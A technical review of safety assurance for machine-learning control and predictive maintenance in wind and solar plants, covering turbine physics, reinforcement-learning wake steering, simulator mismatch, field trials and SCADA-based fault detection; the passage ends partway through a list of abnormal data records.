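# Safety assurance of AI-driven control and predictive maintenance in wind and solar plants: failure modes, fallback design and human oversight

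## How wind and solar plants are controlled, and where machine learning enters

Wind turbines and solar arrays run under automatic control, mostly with nobody on site. Software turns them toward the wind or the sun, sets how much power they deliver and stops them when a part fails. Engineers have traditionally written the rules in that software by hand. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data or simulation, is now used in both control and predictive maintenance. A controller that chooses its actions by such a rule is called a learned controller. Predictive maintenance means scheduling inspection or repair based on data that indicate a developing fault.

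Safety assurance means showing with evidence that such a system will not injure people, start fires, wreck the machine or cut off customers' power, and that a dependable fallback takes over when it goes wrong. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the learned program can affect. A model that can stop a rotor needs very different evidence from one that sends a planner a list of suspect gearboxes, even if the two share most of their code.

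### The turbine

Pao and Johnson, in *A Tutorial on the Dynamics and Control of Wind Turbines* (2009), work through a 2.5-megawatt (MW) machine that shows the basic arrangement well. The rotor drives a generator, usually through a gearbox, inside the nacelle, the housing at the top of the tower. The power available in the wind is

P = ½ρAv³,

where ρ is air density, A the area the blades sweep and v the wind speed. Because of the cube, a doubling of the wind means eight times the power. Below 6 metres per second (m/s) this turbine stands idle. From 6 to 11.7 m/s its controller extracts as much energy as it can. Above 11.7 m/s the controller sheds the surplus to hold output at the rated limit, and at a cut-out speed, typically somewhere between 20 and 30 m/s for large machines, it stops the turbine.

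In the middle range the controller works through generator torque, the resistance that the generator puts up against the rotor. Aerodynamic efficiency depends on the tip-speed ratio λ = ωR/v, where ω is the rotor's speed and R its radius. If λ* is the best ratio and C the efficiency there, a standard control law sets the torque to

τ = Kω², with K = ½ρπR⁵C/λ*³.

When the rotor turns too slowly for the wind, the wind's torque exceeds the generator's and the rotor speeds up, and when it turns too fast, the generator slows it. The control law needs only a measurement of rotor speed, so it does not depend on the anemometer, which usually sits on the nacelle in air that the rotor has already disturbed.

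Above 11.7 m/s, blade pitch control takes over. Motors rotate the blades about their long axes so that they catch less wind, and a feedback loop sets the angle from the current and accumulated error in rotor speed. The pitch motors on a 5 MW turbine turn the blades at up to about 8 degrees a second, so a full 90-degree turn, which points the leading edges into the wind, takes about eleven seconds. Most large turbines yaw, or turn the whole nacelle to face the wind, at under one degree a second because faster turning creates dangerous gyroscopic forces.

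A supervisory controller above these loops starts and stops the turbine and monitors its condition. The next layer up is the plant controller. On a wind farm, it manages power across many turbines and can start them or shut them down, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Wind Turbine Control*. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) records plant signals, often as ten-minute averages, and carries remote commands, so that staff in a distant control room can watch the site and change its settings. The signals listed in lecture slides from the University of Iowa Intelligent Systems Laboratory include gearbox oil and bearing temperatures, vibration in the nacelle and blades, the thickness of the brake linings and whether the tower door is open. Most of these never enter the basic torque and pitch loops, but fault prediction relies on them. Ten-minute averages are suitable for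 tracking a bearing that warms over weeks, but they can hide a five-second gust.

Behind all these ordinary controllers stands a separate protection system, which shuts the machine down when it passes a limit, whatever the controller commands.

### The solar array

A solar panel produces direct current. Installers wire panels in series to make a string, and several strings feed an inverter, which converts their output to the alternating current that the grid uses. The inverter also searches for the voltage at which its panels yield the most power.

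Loutan, Gevorgian and colleagues describe grid tests they ran in August 2016 on a 300 MW solar plant in California, all with conventional control. The plant has 80 inverters of about 4 MW each. Without coordination, each inverter would produce whatever its own panels allowed. The plant controller makes them behave like one large generator. It caps total output at a level set by the operator, limits how quickly output rises or falls, regulates voltage, and lowers output when grid frequency climbs too high. Some inverters cannot reduce output below a certain level without pushing the voltage on the panel side out of range, so the controller stops and restarts individual units to meet a low cap. It also cannot always smooth the drop in output when cloud arrives quickly. Operators can send the controller commands through SCADA. During the tests, First Solar, which built the plant, supervised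 it and changed its settings from an operations centre in Tempe, Arizona.

Many large solar arrays use trackers, which are motorised mounts that tilt rows of panels to follow the sun. In the American manufacturer Nextracker's system, each row has its own small solar module, battery, motor and controller, and an on-site industrial computer commands the rows by radio (pv magazine USA, *Study shows that Nextracker's machine learning software improves solar plant output*, 2022). The rows can therefore keep moving if mains power or outside communications fail.

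### Four degrees of authority

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, sort industrial uses of AI by layer, from field sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. They place predictive models mostly in the operational layers and large language models mostly in the business layers. To judge how much harm a wrong output can do, it is more useful to consider what happens between the model's output and the machine's movement than the layer alone.

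Wake steering means turning an upstream turbine slightly out of the wind so that the air it has slowed misses the turbine behind it. A turbine's yaw offset is the angle between the direction it faces and the wind direction.

| What the learned system does | Turbine | Solar array | Commercial use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Flags a gearbox bearing that runs hotter than its load explains | Flags a string whose current lags behind its neighbours' | Both |
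| Proposes settings | Drafts yaw offsets for an engineer to approve | Suggests an output cap for an operator to enter | Unclear for both |
| Changes settings within limits | Trims yaw or pitch inside a band that engineers fixed | Adjusts the angle of each tracker row | Solar; wind mainly research |
| Carries out a safety function | Triggers an emergency stop | Detects an electric arc and breaks the circuit | Solar; wind a proposal at most |

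Advice is the oldest and least contentious use. To show how an owner might assess it, CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a hypothetical predictive-maintenance system for an industrial generator, which should warn of failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early, which seems too lenient. If a plant lengthens its inspection intervals because the model has reported no faults, any fault the model missed goes unexamined for longer, and the plant is giving the model more authority than "advice" suggests. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies do warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

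When a system proposes settings, the agencies recommend putting each proposal through the plant's existing change-approval process. Their table of examples includes operator decision support, but it mixes established uses with potential ones, so it does not prove that wind or solar operators buy such tools.

Solar trackers provide the clearest commercial example of a learned system that changes settings by itself. Nextracker's *TrueCapture* combines sensors, weather forecasts and machine learning to keep adjusting the tracking of each row. In its results for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the company, now called Nextpower, reported a booking for a 552 MW project at Cold Creek, Texas, that includes TrueCapture. The booking shows that customers pay for the product, but not how the software behaves in a storm. Learned yaw and pitch control for wind turbines is still mainly a research topic.

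Solar has also gone further than wind in handing a safety function to AI. An arc is a current that jumps a gap at a worn connector or damaged cable, and it can start a fire. An arc-fault circuit interrupter detects the electrical noise of an arc and breaks the circuit; pv magazine's *Preventing fires with AI* dates the American code requirement for arc detection in solar arrays to 2011. The noise is faint, about 0.1% of the normal current signal according to Huawei's *Technical White Paper* (2020), and detectors often miss it. Huawei developed a detector that it describes as AI, and by May 2020 it had shipped 25,000 inverters with this "intelligent" arc detection to 54 countries. Sungrow's *Tested and Proven*, a press release, announces a similar AI-based function inside a commercial inverter. These are manufacturers' statements, and they don't specify how much of each detector is learned.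 *Whitepaper*, by Makrides, Norton and colleagues (2024), reports field tests of the Huawei equipment, and its contributors include partners from outside the university. Inverters stay in service for years, so many units from this generation should still be in use in 2026.

There is no evidence of anything comparable for the turbine's emergency stop. The closest published work is *Optimizing Safety Supervisors for Wind Turbines using Barrier Certificates* (2014), in which Laurijsse, Wisniewski and Weiland present a shutdown supervisor that combines several measurements, whereas the usual supervisor uses only rotor speed. They computed it from equations of motion, without machine learning, and verified it on a reference model of a 5 MW turbine.

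The difference between the two industries probably comes from the signals. Rotor speed is easy to measure, and a fixed threshold catches the worst cases. An arc has no comparably simple measure, which makes pattern recognition attractive for a task where a miss can burn down a building. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution wherever AI acts directly on control, since trouble can escalate before operators notice, and they say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The advice about direct control applies to arc detectors, but the warning about large language models does not, because an arc detector is a far narrower signal classifier.

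### The hazards, and the difference between losing money and losing safety

Five kinds of harm matter for these plants:

- Overspeed and structural failure. If the generator suddenly stops resisting while the wind still blows, the rotor accelerates until the blades pitch or something breaks. Large gusts and faulty hardware can also push loads past what the tower and blades can bear.
- Thrown blades or ice. At a tip-speed ratio of 7 in a 10 m/s wind, a blade tip moves at 70 m/s, roughly 250 kilometres an hour, and anything that comes loose near the tip starts with that speed. Geisler (2023), in *Industrial Practice of Wind Turbine Control*, counts blade icing among the conditions that a modern turbine has to cope with.
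- Fire and electric shock. Arcs are the main concern on rooftops. Panels also produce voltage whenever light falls on them, so switching off the inverter does not by itself make the cables on the panel side safe to touch.
- Injury to technicians. A rotor, a yaw drive or a tracker row can start to move while someone is working on it, and a person who sends the command from another state may not know that anyone is there.
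- Sudden loss of supply to the grid. One controller commands all 300 MW of the California plant, so one wrong command can remove all of it at once.

Many of a learned controller's errors will cause none of these. Pao and Johnson point out that a common 5% error in the assumed best tip-speed ratio loses around 1% to 3% of the energy in the middle wind range. For a 100 MW wind farm running at 35% of capacity, which produces about 307 gigawatt-hours a year, a 1% loss at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour costs the owner about $123,000 a year but injures nobody.

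Depending on the weather, an error in the same software can waste energy or damage equipment. A slightly wrong pitch angle wastes energy in a light wind but may overload a blade in a gale. An arc detector that trips on a healthy array costs some hours of generation, while one that misses a real arc may allow a fire that destroys the roof. A reported energy gain, or a single accuracy percentage that combines false trips with missed arcs, is therefore almost useless for judging safety. Pao and Johnson warn that an emergency stop can itself damage a turbine and should happen only when there is reason to suspect a failure.

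### Distribution shift, safe state and fallback

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Electronic Design's *Applying Edge AI to DC Arc Fault Detection (Part 3)* warns that an arc detection model with 99.9% accuracy in the laboratory could drop to the low 80s under cable layouts, temperatures and electrical interference that its training data did not cover. This figure was not measured in the field. Turbine data also shifts as parts wear and debris builds up on the blades.

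Hand-written automation has a version of the same weakness. In the California tests, Loutan and colleagues needed to know how much power the plant could have produced at each moment. They left one inverter running at its full available output and multiplied by 79 to estimate the rest. The estimate was good enough under a clear August sky, but they wrote that its accuracy would fall significantly under moving cloud, because one corner of a very large site would no longer represent the whole. Anyone can see this assumption in the formula, whereas the corresponding assumption in a trained model is spread across the training data, and engineers may find it only when it fails.

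A safe state is a condition in which a given hazard is under control, such as a turbine with its blades turned out of the wind. A state that is safe for one hazard may not be safe for another. Turning the blades controls overspeed, but a technician in the hub also needs the rotor locked. Disconnecting a 300 MW plant may protect its equipment but immediately create the supply loss that the grid operator fears. Reaching a safe state also takes time, including the eleven seconds of pitching mentioned above. Laurijsse and colleagues therefore call a turbine's condition safe only if a shutdown started from it never passes through a damaging condition, so a turbine can be unsafe while still within every physical limit.

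A fallback is the simpler controller, fixed setting or shutdown that takes over when operators or monitoring software can no longer trust the main controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to give every AI-enabled process a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set the thresholds for switching in advance. A turbine could fall back on the torque law above, and a solar tracker on a formula that computes the sun's position from the date and time. A fallback can keep the plant generating, whereas the protection system stops the machine. But a fallback helps only if the original fault does not also affect it. If a wind vane has come loose, a backup yaw controller that reads the same vane will point the turbine in the same wrong direction.

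## Learned control of turbines and wind farms, and how it fails

Much of the research on learned control in wind power concerns wake steering, which turns the front turbines partly away from the wind so that their wakes, the slow, turbulent air behind them, miss the next row. This reduces the front turbines' output. Ordinary controllers point every turbine straight into the wind to maximise its own output, which the literature calls greedy control. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, is one way to decide how far each turbine should turn.

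### What a turn costs and what it earns

Take two turbines, one directly behind the other. A rotor turned by an angle γ meets only the part of the wind that blows squarely through it, v cos γ. Since power goes with the cube of wind speed, the simplest estimate of the front turbine's output is

P₁(γ) = P₁(0) × cosᵖ γ, with p = 3.

The turn pays only if the second turbine gains more than the first one loses:

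P₂(γ) − P₂(0) > P₁(0) × (1 − cosᵖ γ).

Suppose the front turbine makes 2,000 kilowatts (kW) when it faces the wind, and the one in its wake makes 1,000 kW. Turning the front turbine 20 degrees away from the wind cuts its output by 17%, or 340 kW, so the second turbine's output has to rise by more than a third before the pair produces more power in total. Small turns lose little power (about 1% at 5 degrees), but they hardly move the wake.

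Real rotors rarely follow the cube exactly. Fitted exponents are often nearer 2 and sometimes above 3, depending on the turbine, how its torque and pitch loops respond to the turn, and how the wind changes between the bottom and top of the rotor. With an exponent of 2, the same 20-degree turn reduces the first turbine's output by 234 kW. If the second turbine's output rises to 1,300 kW, the farm gains 66 kW with an exponent of 2 but loses 40 kW with an exponent of 3. A designer who uses the wrong exponent can therefore keep a turbine turned away from the wind all year and lose money.

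*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (Su, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a wind tunnel test of a learned yaw controller on three model turbines, each with a rotor 1.1 metres across. The front turbine lost power in most wind directions. The two behind it gained power, in some directions by more than 100%, and the row as a whole produced about 10% more than under greedy control. Three turbines nearly in line with the wind are close to the best case for wake steering, and no commercial farm has wind blowing along its rows all year.

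### How a controller learns the offsets

Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulate three turbines in line with the wind and give each its own learned controller. Every ten seconds, each controller receives six numbers: the wind speed and direction averaged over the farm, the turbine's own yaw offset, and a rolling mean of each of these three. The researchers chose these inputs because an ordinary SCADA system can supply them. The controller can change only its turbine's yaw offset, by up to 30 degrees either way, and does not control blade pitch, generator torque or emergency shutdown. The nacelle turns at no more than a quarter of a degree per second, so a 30-degree turn takes at least two minutes.

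The basic reward compares the farm with itself:

r = (average farm power under the learned controller ÷ average farm power under greedy control) − 1.

*How to craft a deep reinforcement learning policy* (Kadoche, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works better to reward a controller for its power relative to ordinary, greedy control in the same wind than for power alone. A reward of 0.04 means 4% more power than greedy control would have produced. If the reward were power alone, the controller would score highly in strong wind however badly the turbines were positioned, and training would favour performance in strong winds at the expense of other conditions. In a simulator, the program gets the baseline by running a second copy of the farm under greedy control. On a real farm, an owner who wants the controller to keep learning has to estimate what the turbines would otherwise have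 produced.

Training then repeats a loop many thousands of times. One neural network, the actor, proposes a yaw command. The simulator computes how the turbines and airflow respond and returns the reward. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state, and the program adjusts the actor toward actions that the critic predicts will earn high reward. The commands are partly random during training so that the controller tries unfamiliar offsets, which may work better.

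The critic has to look ahead because turning a turbine reduces power immediately, while the gain comes later. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (Nilsen, Quick and colleagues, 2026) simulates a square of four 10 MW turbines, with five rotor diameters between neighbours. Air moving at 10 m/s covers that distance, roughly 900 metres, in a minute and a half, and the slower air in a wake takes longer. The training discounts later rewards by 1% per ten-second step, so a reward a quarter of an hour away still counts for about 40% of an immediate one. The training can therefore account for a wake reaching the next turbine, but not for crack growth, which takes far longer.

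After training, engineers can freeze the controller and install it as it is, or let it keep learning. Nilsen and colleagues sketch a staged route in which the controller first imitates a conventional optimiser, then improves in a simulator that models moving wakes, and finally adjusts to the real plant. Su and colleagues instead trained a controller without a simulator, using logged measurements from simpler controllers. They then used it to run the wind-tunnel turbines, added the new data to the log and retrained it, and went through this cycle three times. Farms already record this kind of data, but if their turbines have always faced the wind, the log won't show the effects of yaw offsets. Someone has to deliberately command a variety of offsets to collect that data.

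Mole and colleagues (2025) produced the highest-fidelity result so far by coupling a learned controller directly to a large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger swirls in turbulent air instead of averaging them away. Their controller raised farm output by 4.30% over baseline operation, compared with 2.19% for the best fixed offsets found by an automated search. This suggests that about half the benefit came from reacting to the turbulence as it passed.

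In other studies, learned control has had a smaller advantage over conventional wake steering, which usually relies on a lookup table. The table lists the best offset for each wind direction and speed. In simulations by Nilsen and colleagues, a table gained 5.96% and the learned controller slightly over 6% after 500,000 training steps. Su and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well in the wind tunnel, and wrote that the remaining difference would probably be too small to measure on a full-scale farm. They think learning is more attractive for farms where turbines are often out of service or curtailed, because nobody could compute a table for every combination, but they have not yet tested this.

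### Damage that the reward leaves out

A reward based only on power does not discourage wear. A yawed rotor meets the air unevenly, and when a turbine stands half in a wake, each blade passes through fast and slow air on every revolution. Some designers, including Su and colleagues, add a penalty for large yaw offsets, which keeps the turns moderate. This penalty is a crude proxy for fatigue because it ignores the direction of the turn, and turning one way can relieve the blades while turning the same amount the other way overloads them.

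Åstrand and colleagues address fatigue directly. They use the damage-equivalent load, meaning the size of a regular, repeated load that would do as much harm as the irregular loads on the blade, and apply it to the bending at the blade root. A neural network, trained on detailed structural simulations, estimates this load from the last ten minutes of wind across four sectors of the rotor. The program then compares the worst-loaded turbine under learned control with the worst-loaded turbine under greedy control. If the increase Δ exceeds an allowance Δmax, the reward falls:

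r = power gain + (Δmax − Δ), whenever Δ > Δmax.

The team trained separate sets of controllers with allowances of 10%, 20% and 30%, and one set with no limit. All of them produced more power than greedy control. Without a limit, blade loads fell on the front turbine and rose on the one directly behind it. In turbulence that had not occurred in training, the 20% and 30% versions largely kept loads within their allowances, but the 10% version's loads hovered around its limit and crossed it. The 10% version also produced more power than the 20% version despite its stricter limit, so a comparison based on output alone would have favoured the controller that exceeded its limit.

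A penalty in the reward works only during training. It discourages breaches on average across the turbulence in the training set, but once the controller is frozen, nothing stops it from exceeding the load allowance. The test was also small, with one set of controllers per allowance and a single 50-minute simulation, and the researchers call for more testing. Their load estimate averages over ten minutes, so it can miss the effect of a turbine swinging back and forth. The rule also compares only the most heavily loaded turbine in each case, so a lightly loaded turbine could take on far more than 10% extra load without a penalty.

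The allowances also permit more fatigue damage than their size suggests. For glass-fibre blades, engineers commonly assume that fatigue damage grows with about the tenth power of the load. On that assumption, a load 10% higher does 2.6 times the damage per hour, and one 30% higher does nearly 14 times. A blade with spare design life can bear this for some hours a year, provided someone keeps track of those hours.

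### Errors in the simulator

Training pushes a controller toward the actions that score best, and some actions score well only because the simulator is wrong about them. In the two-turbine example, the 20-degree turn gains about 2% in a simulator that uses an exponent of 2, so training reinforces it. On a site where the true exponent is 3, the same turn loses about 1%. More training in the same simulator does not help, because it only optimizes the controller further for the wrong exponent.

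de Frutos, Corban and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Steering*, give an idea of how large such errors are. They trained a controller for six turbines to make as much power as possible while keeping the noise in a nearby area below 40 decibels, by turning the turbines and reducing their output. Training used FLORIS, a fast simulator in which a change at one turbine reaches the next instantly. For testing they moved the controller to FAST.Farm, a slower program that follows the wakes as they travel. Before calibration, the two programs disagreed about turbine power by 15% on average, but by only 7% when all turbines faced the wind. Calibration brought these figures down to 7% and 2%. In both cases the disagreement was worst with the turbines turned, which is exactly where a wake-steering controller operates. Some of the error cancels when one compares two runs of the same simulator. Still, a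 promised gain of 3% or 4% from a model with a 7% error needs confirmation from somewhere else.

In the training simulator, the controller lost about 2% of power on average relative to unrestricted operation, whereas the standard noise-reduction method lost 17%. The controller kept most of its performance without retraining when moved to the second simulator, which is good evidence that such a controller can tolerate some mismatch. It is weaker evidence about a real site, because the team had calibrated the first simulator against the second, on the same six-turbine layout. The two simulators' noise estimates also differed by around 1 decibel, which is a large error given that the unrestricted farm exceeded the limit by only about 4 decibels.

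FAST.Farm's developers have compared the simulator extensively with measurements. However, *WFCRL* (2025), a public test suite for learned wind-farm control, reports no known study of whether yaw settings optimised in FAST.Farm carry over to a real farm.

### The cost of learning on the job

Training a controller on the farm avoids the need for a simulator but reduces output while the controller learns. Nilsen and colleagues found that an untrained controller produced about 12% less than greedy control, a shortfall that would cost the 100 MW farm in the previous section around $4,000 a day at average output. The controllers needed about 250,000 steps to reach a 4% gain, which is 29 days of continuous operation at ten seconds a step. Training would take longer on a real farm, because the simulator constantly supplied winds between 8 and 15 m/s from a useful 30-degree sector. The researchers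 warn that the early phase could last years.

The physical effects on the turbines are a more serious objection than the lost revenue. An untrained controller tries offsets more or less at random, and on a real farm each trial moves a nacelle weighing hundreds of tonnes and changes the loads on the turbine behind it. Nilsen and colleagues removed most of the initial loss by first training the controller to copy a conventional optimiser. With 50 to 200 recorded demonstrations, it started out performing about as well as greedy control. It still explored afterwards, so it still needs limits on what it may try.

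Learned yaw controllers also have to be designed to give smooth commands. When Su and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm, small changes in its inputs produced large changes in the yaw command. Yaw motors are too slow to follow such commands, and trying to would wear them out. The team added a term to the training objective that penalises different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Without it, ordinary sensor noise could have kept the turbines turning back and forth.

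### Winds and neighbours outside the training set

A trained network returns a yaw command for any input, including winds that never occurred in training, and the command carries no sign that it is a guess. The published controllers cover rather narrow sets of conditions:

| Controller | Turbines | Winds in training | Where it ran | Result against greedy control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åstrand and colleagues | 3 | One direction | Simulator with moving wakes | More power in every version; one broke its load limit |
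| Nilsen and colleagues | 4 | A 30-degree sector, 8 to 15 m/s | Simulator with moving wakes | Slightly over 6% more power |
| de Frutos and colleagues | 6 | One direction, 8 to 15 m/s | Two simulators | About 2% less power, within a noise limit |
| Kadoche and colleagues | 19 | All directions | Simulator with instant wakes | Up to 14% more power |
| Su and colleagues | 3 scaled | A 30-degree sector, one wind speed | Wind tunnel | About 10% more power |

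Kadoche and colleagues covered the widest range of conditions, but with the crudest physics. They trained for every wind direction and for imperfect forecasts in a simulator that did not model wakes travelling downstream. Su and colleagues used real airflow in a wind tunnel, but covered fewer conditions. They replayed five days of wind directions from a site in northern Germany, compressed into 90 minutes, and their training data included runs under the same records that they used for the test. The 10% gain therefore shows that learning from logged data works, but it is little evidence of how the controller would perform in wind outside those five days.

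None of these experiments included storm conditions. Developers came closer with a learned blade-pitch controller for a floating turbine, which they trained in simulation and tested in a wave basin, with part of the system simulated in software. The controller held generator speed and the platform steadier than a conventional controller did in most conditions, but generator speed overshot in extreme wind. Because such an error can lead to overspeed, learned pitch control needs much stronger evidence than learned yaw control.

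Even the permitted range of angles differs between experiments. De Frutos and colleagues allow offsets of up to 40 degrees from the wind, while in the simulator used by Kadoche and colleagues, a turbine shuts down for safety beyond 20 degrees. A controller trained under the first rule could therefore shut down the front row of a wind farm whose turbines follow the second. Fixed limits in ordinary software easily prevent this, provided the installer checks them against the turbine's own limit.

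A farm can also change while the wind stays the same. If one turbine stops for maintenance, its wake disappears, and the offset that protected the machine behind it now reduces power output without any benefit. The controllers of Åstrand and colleagues would have little means of detecting this, since each receives farm-wide averages and its own yaw offset, but no signal that a neighbour has stopped. Training several controllers at once is also difficult. They share one reward, so a controller can score well for a gain that its neighbour produced, and each has to learn while the others are still changing their behaviour. When the wind direction crosses the line of the row, the best offset changes sign, and two turbines that switch at different times may steer their wakes onto each other's neighbours. Åstrand and colleagues plan to extend the method to larger layouts, which have many more such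 combinations of turbines.

### What has run on real turbines

Wake steering itself has a fair record on commercial farms. Fleming, Annoni and colleagues (2017) modified the yaw controllers of turbines at an operating offshore farm in China, using a strategy they had designed from physics-based models. The most relevant recent trial is by the British renewable energy company RES, whose *Wake steering at scale* (2026) reports a preliminary gain of 0.6% across a 21-turbine commercial farm, with up to 2.5% on some pairs of turbines. The target was a gain of 1% in annual output.

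The trial, which began in late 2025, alternated 50 minutes with the new control on and 50 minutes with it off, so both settings ran in much the same weather. On a real farm, this comparison substitutes for the second copy that a simulator can run. RES combined wake steering with "consensus control", in which turbines pool their wind-direction readings, so the 0.6% gain may not all come from steering. RES sells the product and ran the trial, though it checked the result using a published open-source method and a ground-based laser wind sensor. For the 100 MW farm, a 0.6% gain would be worth about $74,000 a year. RES describes the controller as its own technology and does not call it learned, so the trial shows what wake steering can gain on a working farm, but not whether a learned controller would achieve the same gain safely.

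The other prominent field test also involved no learning. In an abstract in WindEurope's *Presentations* (2026), Daipeng Zhang of the German engineering company IAV describes a new controller that ran for more than 1,100 hours without a fault on a 6 MW-class turbine in Inner Mongolia. It uses model predictive control. At each step, the software predicts the turbine's next movements from equations, chooses the best commands within the machine's limits, carries out the first and recalculates. IAV proposes reinforcement learning only for a higher layer, which was not part of the field test and would adjust how much weight each turbine's controller gives to power and to wear.

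IAV's preparation for the field test is still a useful example for anyone testing a learned controller. Engineers first ran the software against a simulated turbine, then on the real control hardware connected to a simulation. They rehearsed starts, shutdowns, grid voltage dips and changes in grid frequency before running it on a real turbine. The 1,100 hours amount to 46 days on one machine, and a later section calculates how little such a run can prove about rare failures.

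Learned control has, however, run on real turbines at least once. In the ALICE project, Siemens, the Technical University of Berlin and the company IdaLab combined reinforcement learning with neural networks so that turbines could use their own operating data to improve their settings. According to *Optimizing how wind turbines work with machine learning* (2014), the partners tested this in 2013 on up to eight turbines at two small wind farms in Spain and Sweden. Siemens's researchers estimated the gain at around 1% more electricity a year in moderate winds, with less wear. That gain is of the same order as RES's and far below most of the simulated gains.

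The project did not lead to any documented fleet of self-learning turbines. Its successor worked on making learned models explainable and tested its methods on industrial data. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *ALICE III*, the project manager at Siemens rejects "black-box solutions where nobody knows how they came about". In *Research*, DEIF, a Danish maker of turbine controls, reports encouraging preliminary results from a test project with machine-learned yaw positioning, but this is a vendor's announcement and should carry little weight. Fraunhofer IWES, a German wind research institute, says of its KI4Wind project that, as far as the partners know, nobody has yet put AI-supported control of operating parameters into practice in the field. That seems to conflict with ALICE, but the partners probably meant lasting use rather than a trial.

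As of October 2026, there appears to be no published account of a learned wake-steering controller in routine service on a commercial wind farm, and no documented case of a learned controller damaging a turbine. The lack of documented damage is weak evidence of safety, because eight turbines in 2013 and a few test projects provide very little running time, and owners have little reason to publish the cause of a cracked blade. Fatigue from a badly chosen reward would also surface years later, as a part that wore out early. An investigator would need a record of every offset the software had commanded to trace the wear back to the controller.

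## Fault prediction from operating data: missed faults and false alarms

A part that wears out early usually gives some warning first. Friction in a damaged bearing, for example, gradually heats it above its usual temperature for that wind and load. Predictive maintenance looks for such changes while there is still time to order a part and book a crane. Abnormal behaviour on wind turbines often goes undetected for months, according to *From months to days* by Terzi (2026), who manages the performance of wind, solar and battery plants at the energy company ENGIE.

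Evidence on fault prediction is more realistic than most evidence on learned control because it comes from real turbine failures. But researchers nearly always test their models on old records, so nobody has to use the predictions to decide whether to stop a turbine or send a crew.

### From healthy data to an alarm

Serious failures are rare and varied, so there are seldom enough examples to train a program to recognise each one. The usual alternative is a normal-behaviour model, which learns how a healthy machine's signals relate to each other and flags deviations. Murgia, Verbeke and colleagues (2023), in *Discussion on the Suitability of SCADA-Based Condition Monitoring*, built one for eight 2 MW turbines in Italy, using 11.5 years of ten-minute SCADA records.

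They first selected healthy data. For each turbine they took two years without drivetrain repairs, long enough to cover every season despite stoppages, and kept only records in which the drivetrain was warm from running. They then trained a neural network to predict the temperature of a gearbox bearing from the past hour of nine other signals, including wind speed, power and outside temperature. On new data, the program computes the error, or residual:

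r = measured temperature − predicted temperature.

On healthy turbines, the average size of this error stayed below 1°C for years after training. The researchers set each turbine's alarm threshold at three standard deviations of its errors during training. They averaged the error over a rolling year so that one hot afternoon could not raise an alarm.

Four of the eight turbines later had a drivetrain failure or a major replacement, and the residual crossed the threshold beforehand on all four. The other four were controls. Their residuals stayed low until 2020 but rose above 1°C in the final year, which could mean that new faults were developing or that the model was going out of date. A threshold that suited two of the failing turbines would have raised the alarm years early on the other two. Warning times varied so much that Murgia and colleagues consider the method suitable for detecting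 a fault but of limited use for predicting when the part will fail.

Four out of four is a good result, but it benefits from hindsight, because the team chose which pattern to monitor after looking at the residuals from the period before these failures. It also modelled two other temperatures and dropped them after seeing the results. For the generator bearing, the residuals drifted further on the healthy turbines than on the failing ones. The gearbox oil appeared to run too cool on one failing turbine, probably because the model used the bearing temperature as an input, so a hot bearing raised the predicted oil temperature above the actual one.

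Other models check all the signals together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main patterns in which signals rise and fall together, then tries to rebuild each new record from those patterns alone. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, use this reconstruction error as their fault score:

s(x) = (1/p) ‖x − PᵀPx‖².

Here x is one record, with each signal expressed in standard deviations from its mean. The number of signals is p, and P holds the retained patterns, one per row. PᵀPx is the rebuilt record, and the double bars mean the length of the difference between x and the rebuilt record.

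Suppose the two signals are power and gearbox temperature, which normally rise and fall together, and the model keeps only that pattern. A record of (2, 2), with both signals high, fits the pattern exactly and scores 0. A record of (−1, 1), with low power and a warm gearbox, contains none of the pattern, so the model rebuilds it as (0, 0) and the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Neither signal is unusual by itself, so separate limits on power and temperature would miss this record. Liu and colleagues keep enough patterns to explain at least 99% of the variation, so the average score on the fitting data is at most 0.01, and a score of 1 stands out.

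To set the threshold, they score a later block of healthy data that the model has not seen, sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of healthy records that the designer is willing to flag and the brackets mean rounding up. With 6,000 records, about six weeks of data, and α = 0.005, the threshold is the 5,971st score. If later healthy data behaved the same way, the model would flag one record in 200. That still amounts to 0.7 flags per turbine per day, or about 70 a day on a farm of 100 turbines, which is why practical systems also require persistence.

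### Curtailment and stoppages in the "healthy" data

A model of normal operation needs training data from healthy turbines, but SCADA records often don't show whether a turbine was healthy. Operators also curtail turbines (hold output below what the wind allows) and stop them for repairs or tests. If these periods stay in the training data unmarked, the model learns them as normal.

Curtailment in the training data can make an alarm much less sensitive. Suppose a model predicts bearing temperature from wind speed alone, and healthy readings scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1°C. An alarm set at three standard deviations then triggers at 3°C above normal. If the operator curtailed the turbine for a fifth of the training period, and the bearing ran 10°C cooler in the same wind during that time, the prediction drops by 2°C and the standard deviation grows to about 4.1°C.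 The alarm now triggers only at 10.4°C above the healthy temperature in uncurtailed operation, so it would miss a bearing that runs 8°C too hot. Adding power as an input would help, because the model could then account for the lower load.

Buchberg and Nielsen (2025), in *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, had to clean such data from 15 wind farms with turbines made by the Danish manufacturer Vestas. They found four kinds of abnormal record:

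- The turbine produces nothing although there is enough wind.
- The turbine runs steadily below its capacity, often because the operator has curtailed it.
- Isolated readings make no sense, because a sensor failed or because a ten-minute average straddles a start or stop.
- The controller deliberately reduces power in strong wind to limit the loads.

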